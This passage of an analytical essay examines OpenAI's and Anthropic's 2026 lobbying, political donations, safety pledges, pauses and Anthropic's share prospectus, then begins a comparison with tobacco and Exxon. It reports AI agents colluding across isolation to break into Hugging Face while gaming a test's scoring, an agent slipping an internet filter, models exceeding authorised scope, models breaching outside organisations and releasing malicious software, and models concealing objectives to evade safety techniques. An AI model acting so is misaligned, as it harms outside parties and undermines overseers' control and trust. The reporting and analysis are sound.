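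Lehane also argued that a patchwork of state rules would divert startups' resources. Yet in September he proposed applying frontier safety rules only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. If state rules are limited in the same way, startups outside the frontier would have little to comply with, and inconsistencies between states would mostly burden companies like OpenAI.

He made a better case for federal testing. States don't have access to classified information about weapons, and few could hire enough specialists to evaluate a frontier model. But a state doesn't need classified information to fine a company that hides an accident or ignores its own safety plan. The difference in expertise is a reason to make Washington mainly responsible for testing, but not a reason for a general ban on stricter state rules.

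Still, OpenAI's preference for federal regulation is coherent and fairly long-standing. The company has also become willing to accept stricter federal rules. It offered voluntary cooperation in March 2025, and by June 2026 it was asking for mandatory audits and incident reports. That change is some evidence against the view that OpenAI calls for federal regulation only to avoid being regulated.

### Leading the Future

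Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to pay for a campaign against candidates who favoured strict regulation. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants one national framework to override state laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave a total of $50 million, according to Reuters. In June, the Los Angeles Times put the sum linked to the firm at $100 million.

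Its Republican committee is American Mission, its Democratic committee is Think Big, and its nonprofit, Build American AI, runs ads for a national standard. The strategy comes from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 in 2024. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* explains that both groups advertise on subjects voters already care about, often without mentioning the industry.

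Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its early ads criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, although one of the group's donors was a Palantir co-founder. The group spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First, a rival network that Anthropic supports, spent about $15 million to help him. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

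Bores's defeat is therefore weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation, and the candidate who beat him did not oppose it. But other legislators may have learned that writing an AI safety law could bring millions of dollars of attack ads. Doug Calidas, who works for the same safety group as Carson, told Bloomberg that members of both parties were "scared" of a repeat of Fairshake's campaign. If that fear deters legislators, the group behind the attack ads can influence laws without winning many elections.

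The group won few close races in November. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* puts the spending on her at just over $2 million, but that counts only American Mission. Republicans the group backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

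Dozens of its other candidates won, but that is weak evidence that the money helped. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning should expect 38 victories even if its ads have no effect. The losses don't prove much either, because Democrats did well across the country and most of the Republicans supported by Public First also lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan reported that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

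### Whether Brockman's gift speaks for OpenAI

OpenAI calls the Brockmans' gift personal and makes no such donations itself. In February 2026, CNN's Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane had told staff in a memo that the company would not give to super PACs or political nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. Employees were free to support whomever they liked.

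How much OpenAI has spent trying to buy influence depends heavily on whether we count Brockman's gift to Leading the Future as the company's spending. OpenAI reported spending about $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 combined, and the gift is more than four times that.

Not every employee's donation should be attributed to the employer. One of the main donors to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, was an OpenAI employee who works on safety, and nobody treats that gift as OpenAI's endorsement of Bores. Counting staff donations as the company's only when they go to opponents of regulation would assume the answer before examining the evidence.

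But Brockman helped found OpenAI and speaks for it in formal dealings with the government. The Los Angeles Times also noted reports that Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, had helped to conceive Leading the Future. The Wall Street Journal reported that he discussed the idea with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before the launch. According to WIRED, Lehane also advised Brockman on his political spending, and Brockman described that spending as serving OpenAI's mission.

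A sensible rule would be to count an executive's gift as evidence about the company if company officials helped plan it or the executive says it serves the company's purposes. If these reports are accurate, that rule excludes the gift from the Dream NYC donor and includes Brockman's. Brockman's gift is then evidence of what some of OpenAI's leaders want, which is weaker than an official position but more informative than a private citizen's politics.

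The group and OpenAI also both want a national standard that displaces state laws, so a defender could say that Brockman was simply helping to elect people who would pass one. He wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". The campaign against Bores is harder to explain. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but Brockman, its president, helped to fund an $8.1 million effort to defeat one of the law's authors. Someone could like the law and still think Bores would go too far in Congress, but a legislator who watched that race would reasonably doubt that OpenAI's leaders welcomed Bores's work.

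In September the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Reuters relayed the report, and the group declined to comment on it. The couple may have changed their minds about regulation, or thought that the money was wasted or that the publicity was hurting OpenAI. The first gift counts against OpenAI, so by the same rule the withdrawal counts slightly in its favour.

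### The Hugging Face breach and the September call

OpenAI made its strongest request for regulation after its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

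In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) contrasted the request with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. OpenAI wanted developers to have to notify victims promptly in writing if a model got past another organisation's security and reached protected systems or data. This rule would have helped Hugging Face if OpenAI had noticed the break-in itself.

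On 9 September OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues an aim in ways its developers did not intend. He added that governments should agree on when AI development should slow or stop. This went further than OpenAI's requests in June, which did not include a power to stop releases, but Lehane did not say who should be able to order a company to stop.

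The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) also listed compulsory safety tests before deployment among OpenAI's requests. This slightly overstates what OpenAI asked for. Lehane said OpenAI had introduced such a test for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company, but he did not include one in his list for Congress.

Lehane endorsed four California bills at the same time, including SB 813 on independent assessments and AB 1405 on AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before, and said it had changed its position because of recent advances in AI. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only the governor's decision.

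The September call relied on the June blueprint, which demanded preemption, though the call did not repeat that demand. If Congress adopted the blueprint, the federal law would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Residents of those states might lose little at first, because the federal duties would resemble those in the state laws. They would lose more later, when a new danger appeared and their states could not respond.

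OpenAI's own request that California add a duty to report break-ins illustrates the problem. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Section 9(b) would probably have prevented California from adding the duty, because it would have been a new obligation on incident reporting. OpenAI would have had to persuade Congress instead. Lehane wrote in September that making state laws consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and a federal floor is the simplest way to avoid freezing them.

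The Next Web objects instead that large laboratories already do nearly everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would cost them little, while smaller companies would have to build a compliance department. David Sacks made the same regulatory capture argument against Anthropic, but it is less convincing against a proposal limited to the few laboratories with the most capable models. The objection does show that OpenAI gave up little by making the request. The company also presented its preferred state bills as steps towards a national standard while saying nothing about a Florida proposal to let the state suspend AI companies.

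### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's decisions about its own models are better evidence than its policy papers. In August, according to Axios, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a wider pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Then Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

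A company that delays training and withholds a model risks losing customers and falling behind its rivals. OpenAI did both while preparing to sell shares, when investors would have been especially interested in its growth. These decisions support its claim that it takes the risk of losing control seriously, much as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview supported its warnings about cyberattacks.

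The two pauses don't prove that OpenAI would put safety before profit in general. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and alarmed investors, so a company worried only about money might also have paused. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between them, and outsiders can't calculate how much revenue it lost by shelving the later model. A long pause that let a competitor take the lead would be a much harder test of OpenAI's priorities.

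### The White House accord

On 29 September Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI. The signatories agreed to accept outside audits and to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as Reuters reported. OpenAI's agents had done that in July. If they did it again, the accord would not allow Hugging Face or another victim to sue, though existing law might.

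OpenAI can sign a voluntary agreement and still want a binding law. Lehane had written three weeks earlier that industry standards should complement mandatory rules. The danger is that legislators will treat the agreement as a reason to delay a law. The table compares the agreement with the other documents in this dispute.

| Document | What it could enforce against a developer | What it would do to state laws |
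|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband money |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Nothing | Ask Congress for a single national standard |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety duties, with fines of up to $1 million per day, if enacted | Block laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Its safety duties, if enacted | Block new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
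| FRONTIER Act outline, November | Its expanded safety duties, if enacted | Displace weaker laws and preserve stronger ones |
| OpenAI's call, September | Nothing | Support some state bills until Congress acts |
| White House accord, September | Nothing | Leave them unchanged |

### OpenAI on the four questions

OpenAI's official lobbying mostly matched its public statements in 2026. The company asked for binding federal rules and supported several state bills while it waited for them. Its lobbying matches less well if we count Leading the Future, which attacked an author of a law that OpenAI says it supported. The group is hard to leave out entirely because Lehane reportedly helped plan it.

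OpenAI has given up little so far for its policy positions, because Congress passed none of the proposals and the company was already doing much of what they would require. It gave up more with the pauses and the shelved model. These are the best evidence in this case that OpenAI believes its warnings about losing control of AI, but they don't show whether it would accept a strict law.

None of OpenAI's promises to Washington is enforceable. In September Lehane repeated that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe. He said this obligation came from the company's safety policy, which OpenAI can rewrite whenever it likes. The state laws are more reliable, but they enforce only limited duties. The federal draft contains large fines, but they have no legal force.

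Outsiders could check some of what happened in July, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and METR examined the agents' behaviour. For the pauses, they depended largely on OpenAI's own account. Federal records show Brockman's donation to Leading the Future, but Build American AI's funders are not public. The public has only press reports about what Lehane did to help start the group.

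## Anthropic's policy campaign, safety pledges and stock-market filing

Anthropic has asked for strict rules more often than any other frontier developer, and many people who fear advanced AI trust it more for that reason. But it went public in November 2026 and is worth over $1 trillion, so its financial interest in the rules is as strong as OpenAI's.

### The gifts to Public First Action

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the nonprofit Public First Action in 2025. It campaigns for transparency from AI companies and export controls on advanced chips, and against federal preemption of state AI laws. Allied super PACs support candidates of both parties.

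Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026. The company complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safety efforts, according to Birnbaum in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. The group and an ally first announced advertisements praising one Republican senator's work on children's online safety and another's support for chip export controls. Like their rival Leading the Future, they chose subjects that already appealed to voters.

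A second gift in July brought the total to $40 million. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), Anthropic said that "transparency alone is insufficient" now that models are improving so fast, and that the group could not use either gift to influence an election. This restriction has limited effect because the gifts can free other money for elections. If the group had planned to spend $10 million of other donors' money on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that instead and move the $10 million to elections.

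The gifts are about seven times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, but only about 0.1% of its revenue in that period. They show what Anthropic wants, but not that it would sacrifice much to get it. Amodei also gave $1 million to a super PAC linked to the group, and several employees together gave $2.15 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. These personal gifts are small compared with what Anthropic gave openly, so whether they count as the company's matters much less than it did for Greg Brockman's $25 million.

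### Which rivals the rules would burden

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that damaged startups. Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that thresholds could protect startups. So we can test the accusation by checking who the thresholds exempt.

The main duties in the Illinois audit law, which Anthropic endorsed, apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's June proposal for compulsory testing applies only to models above a computing-power threshold. A startup that trains a small model, or builds a product on someone else's, would have no duties under either. Anthropic and its largest competitors would have to comply, and Google and Meta can afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic.

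The rules would be harder on a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million, but about 0.014% for Anthropic, which had $35 billion in revenue in the year to September 2026. This gives Anthropic an advantage, but a cost of 1% seems unlikely to keep out a company that can already afford to train a frontier model.

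A stronger version of the charge concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wilcox (2026) argues in a hostile opinion piece, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, that these are the real threat to Anthropic, which sells access to models it keeps on its own servers. A government power to block dangerous releases would probably hit open developers harder, because they can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. But a regulator indifferent to Anthropic's profits might want the power for the same reason.

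Export controls on chips are the policy that suits Anthropic best. They burden Chinese developers and chip makers such as Nvidia, cost Anthropic very little, and may leave more chips for American buyers. They may still be good policy, but Anthropic's support for them isn't evidence that it is sincere about catastrophic risk.

Sacks's theory is less able to explain why Anthropic would ask for officials to have the power to block its own models. According to PYMNTS, the US government had briefly shut down two of them over security concerns by July 2026, so Anthropic had good reason to think officials would use such a power against it. The thresholds and this request count against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but they don't rule out that it prefers rules that are easier to follow with its closed business model.

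### The draft bill

In September 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal AI safety bill among a few congressional offices, and somebody gave a copy to the press. The draft would have preempted some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the company had always wanted preemption only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". He pointed out that the draft preserved state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He also promised to revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

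In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz denied that the draft was a very strong standard. He writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, so he is not a natural opponent of Anthropic. He argued mainly that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants, and concluded that Anthropic would be satisfied with a compromise he found unacceptable.

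Cimino said Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. This power would be weaker than a licensing requirement, because the government would have to win in court before it could stop the company. But it goes further than anything OpenAI had asked for, and it resembles the injunctions in California's SB 1047 that worried Amodei in 2024.

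The preemption clause is harder to defend, because Anthropic was funding a group that campaigns against preemption while offering legislators a bill that included some. Cimino explained that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. That is a reasonable basis for a compromise, but the public learned of the offer from a leak, much as it learned of OpenAI's requests to the EU from TIME's documents. Anthropic's public and private positions were closer together than OpenAI's, since the draft still contained binding duties.

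### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous models, in 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability. Anthropic promised that if its models were about to become too capable for its existing safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, Anthropic now relies on publishing roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe.

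A company in a race could sincerely reason this way, and it is consistent with this that Anthropic says it wants a law that binds its rivals too. But several developers are now close together at the frontier. If each adopted Anthropic's new rule, none would pause, because none would have a significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

The change also suggests that embarrassment does little to hold a company to a voluntary pledge. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on this pledge but withdrew it when competition made it hard to keep. The company could evidently bear the embarrassment, since its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

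### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that slowing down for even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time to make them safer (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He also warned that month that within six to twelve months an AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

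Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accept the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, which lends some support to Anthropic's argument that a company at the frontier can influence others by going first.

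The condition fits badly with the warning, because if the danger may be only months away, an agreement among competitors could easily come too late. Anthropic can answer that if it stopped alone, it would lose its position without giving the world an extra year. That answer is fair, but the offer would be more convincing if Anthropic said which companies had to join, how long it would then slow down, and how outsiders would verify it. The companies might also need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so asking Congress for one would help show that Anthropic meant it.

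Amodei sounded less conditional on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said that Anthropic would pace how it trains and releases its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He probably meant that Anthropic would hold back a particular model that failed its tests, but would not slow its overall progress while its rivals continued. Taken literally, however, his statement restores the promise that Anthropic dropped in February.

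| Date | What Anthropic promised | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | No need for a lead over rivals |
| February 2026 | Consider a pause | A significant lead over rivals |
| September 2026 | Accept embedded evaluators | None |
| September 2026 | Slow the pace of development | The industry does the same |
| November 2026 | Take as long as safety requires | None stated |

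### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models, Mythos 5, had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

These specific and damaging admissions are better evidence of honesty than a general warning about AI. They would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had made them before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents two weeks earlier, when people began to examine such tests more closely. They also show that a company known for caution can fail at the basic precaution of keeping a dangerous test away from the real internet.

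Anthropic then halted its external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. These steps deserve about as much weight as OpenAI's pauses.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its share prospectus, the Form S-1, public on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News, 93 of its 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

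Anthropic's filing warns that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to make its successors safe, because the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it harder to measure how well they are aligned. It also says new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

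Anthropic's competitive strategy makes these warnings more worrying. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. In June, Amodei wanted outsiders to test for four dangers, one of which was automated AI research. Anthropic is telling investors that its business depends on something it has told governments to treat as dangerous. It may be right about both, but it has a strong financial reason to decide that the danger is manageable.

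By November, Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due within a year. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more. Anthropic could afford a pause of several months, especially as it could keep selling its existing models, but a pause of several years would be much harder to reconcile with these contracts.

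Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The possible consequences it listed included investigations, harsher enforcement than its rivals face, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, according to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), an Italian report on the filing. Anthropic still expected to keep supporting political groups.

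### Why a prospectus is different from an essay

Amodei can write an essay about extinction without much legal risk, but a prospectus carries more. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact, or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay damages, unless they can show they checked the document with reasonable care.

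This gives a company good reason to get its facts right, but it also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, because investors may sue over a danger the company left out but hardly ever sue over a listed one that never happened. Suppose lawyers would include a danger 95% of the time if it were real and 90% of the time if it were not. If we initially thought there was a 20% chance it was real, seeing it in a prospectus should raise our estimate only to about 21%. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common.

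Such lists don't usually include extinction, but Anthropic could hardly have left it out. Nolan reported that Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity. If the prospectus had omitted a danger that the chief executive discusses in public, investors' lawyers would have noticed. Including it adds very little to what Amodei had already said.

The claims about Anthropic's present situation are better evidence, because investors can sue over false ones. If Anthropic says that its models already conceal their objectives in ways that defeat some safety techniques, there is good reason to believe it, because the admission hurts its product and its own records could contradict it.

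The law still protects investors rather than the public. If a company has to pay damages after a cyberattack, its shareholders lose money and can sue if it described that risk misleadingly. No one would sue if AI killed nearly everyone, so securities law gives Anthropic the least reason to be precise about the danger that matters most.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, makes a related criticism in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). He argues that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, and he wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of risks to the public. The law doesn't require a prospectus to cover those risks. That may weaken his criticism of the filing, but it supports his proposal, because it shows that a very long list of risks can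 leave the public poorly informed.

Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger "quite a lot". He noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and he thought it also understated Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Journalists at Fortune and CBS News were struck by how alarming it was. Both reactions make sense, because Anthropic was much franker than most companies selling shares but milder than its own chief executive had been in September. If the company warned of catastrophe mainly to attract investors, the prospectus would presumably have been more alarming than he was.

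### Who controls Anthropic

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's capabilities could outpace safety. He called this "a governance issue" rather than an ordinary technology risk. If he is right, it matters who has the power to make Anthropic stop.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the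 votes on most other matters.

Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote out Anthropic's leaders for delaying a profitable model. This is an advantage over a normal public company, and it makes Amodei's promise to resist business pressure more plausible. But shareholders also couldn't stop the founders from taking too much risk. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The public has no vote, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the company balances its duties.

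Anthropic completed the listing on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal. That was more than the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised in June, but less than SpaceX's total of $85.7 billion after its underwriters bought extra shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, even though investors had just received 93 pages of warnings. Extinction would ruin the owners of every other investment too, so investors had little reason to mark down Anthropic's shares in particular.

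A month earlier, Anthropic had committed 5% of its shares to a charitable fund, subject to stockholder approval, and ruled out using them for lobbying or political gifts (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The commitment is worth tens of billions of dollars, far more than the company's gifts to Public First Action. It is better evidence of generosity than of fear about catastrophic risk, because the fund becomes richer as Anthropic grows.

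### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's stand against the US military has harmed it more than any other. The company refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models for all lawful purposes, because those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which restricts military contractors' use of its products.

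Anthropic sued, and Nolan reported that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

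The contract Anthropic lost was worth about $200 million, or 0.6% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. An investment firm associated with the president's eldest son also abandoned a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the company. These losses look small now, but Anthropic couldn't have known in February how far the government would go or how quickly its other sales would grow. OpenAI promptly made a deal with the military that lacked the restrictions Anthropic had wanted, so Anthropic's refusal also helped a competitor.

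A company that cared only about money would probably have signed, so the Pentagon dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will lose business over a principle. It is weaker evidence for believing the company's warnings about catastrophic risk, since surveillance and autonomous weapons are mostly separate concerns. The political hostility Anthropic faces for supporting regulation is more relevant to those warnings, but it is hard to separate from the Pentagon dispute.

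A reputation for safety also has commercial value. Anthropic's founders described it to prospective shareholders as a "deeply values-driven organization", and businesses may prefer to buy AI from a supplier they consider careful. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the company's growth comes from this reputation. It can also be a liability. Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and advocacy groups are already suing it and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

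### Anthropic on the four questions

Anthropic's lobbying has matched its public statements better than OpenAI's has. The company publicly asks for binding rules and funds a group that campaigns for them. The leaked bill is the main exception, because it offered Congress some of the preemption that the group opposes.

Anthropic's positions have hurt it more than OpenAI's have hurt OpenAI, mainly through lost government business and political hostility. But Anthropic has not fallen behind its competitors, which acting on its own warnings seems to require. In February it removed the promise that might have forced it to do so, and its September essay did not restore that promise.

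Nobody could enforce Anthropic's original promise to pause, as the company showed by withdrawing it. California can now fine Anthropic for ignoring the safety plan it publishes under state law, but Anthropic decides what the plan contains. Investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus, but not over a decision to race ahead if Anthropic described it honestly.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's finances and voting structure much more easily than before the listing, but they still depend on the company for most of what they know about its models and accidents. Embedded evaluators could change that if they can publish their findings without Anthropic's permission.

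## Tobacco, oil and ozone-destroying chemicals

Outsiders can rarely compare what an AI company says about danger with what its own researchers have found. They can make this comparison for some older industries because lawsuits and journalists have uncovered decades of internal documents. Cigarette makers, the oil company Exxon and the chemical company DuPont all paid for research into whether their products were dangerous, and they used the results in very different ways.

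### The cigarette makers' promise

In December 1953, after experiments had linked tobacco to cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton in New York to plan a response. On 4 January 1954 they published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *Jan. 4, 1954*, an archived account of the campaign, puts the intended audience at 43 million Americans.

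In the advertisement, the companies questioned the recent experiments on mice and said they believed cigarettes were not harmful. They also pledged to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", according to the text published by PBS. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct the research, advised by scientists with no interest in the cigarette business. An honest company worried about its product might have made similar promises.

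The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to carry out this promise, but it was not fully independent. Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below the firm's offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the US Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* argues that the industry's money encouraged universities and health organisations to keep doing research when they should have been acting on it.

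Internal documents show that people in the tobacco industry doubted the scientific value of this research programme. They also show that companies often withheld evidence that smoking was harmful, and knew that their customers were misinformed about the risks.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that they had violated a federal racketeering law by deceiving the public. She found that they had known for at least fifty years that smoking caused disease, had repeatedly denied it, and had suppressed research showing nicotine to be addictive, according to SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*. An appeals court upheld only part of her decision, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip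 Morris USA, et al*. Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they kept appealing, and the corrections did not appear until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

Cigarette companies denied the danger of their product, while AI companies warn of theirs. A denial is very weak evidence of safety, because companies usually deny that what they sell is dangerous. Suppose a company would deny the danger 95% of the time if it were real and 99% of the time if it were not. Its denial should then lower a 20% estimate that the danger is real only to about 19%. A warning can be much stronger evidence, so it is a mistake to dismiss AI companies' warnings because tobacco companies lied.

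The comparison works better for individual findings. A company that talks freely about extinction can still hide an embarrassing test result, and its reputation for candour may make people less likely to look for one. Like the cigarette makers, AI companies pay for much of the research into the safety of their own products. The Frank Statement shows that a company can promise to do this research, hire respectable people to supervise it, and still withhold what it learns. Nobody could enforce the cigarette makers' promise, and outsiders could not check it properly until courts made the companies hand over their files.

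Doctors could study smoking without the industry's help by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Outsiders can't study an AI model that its developer has not released, so an AI company could probably hide a danger more easily than a cigarette company could. If the danger were a catastrophe, a court that established the truth half a century later would also be of little use.

### Exxon's climate forecasts

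Exxon did serious research on global warming and published much of it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, often with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

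Supran and his colleagues compared each projection with measured temperatures up to 2019. They first looked at how much warming it predicted per decade. But a good climate model can fail that test if its users guess wrongly about future emissions. So they also compared warming with the change in "forcing", the extra heating effect of greenhouse gases, in watts per square metre:

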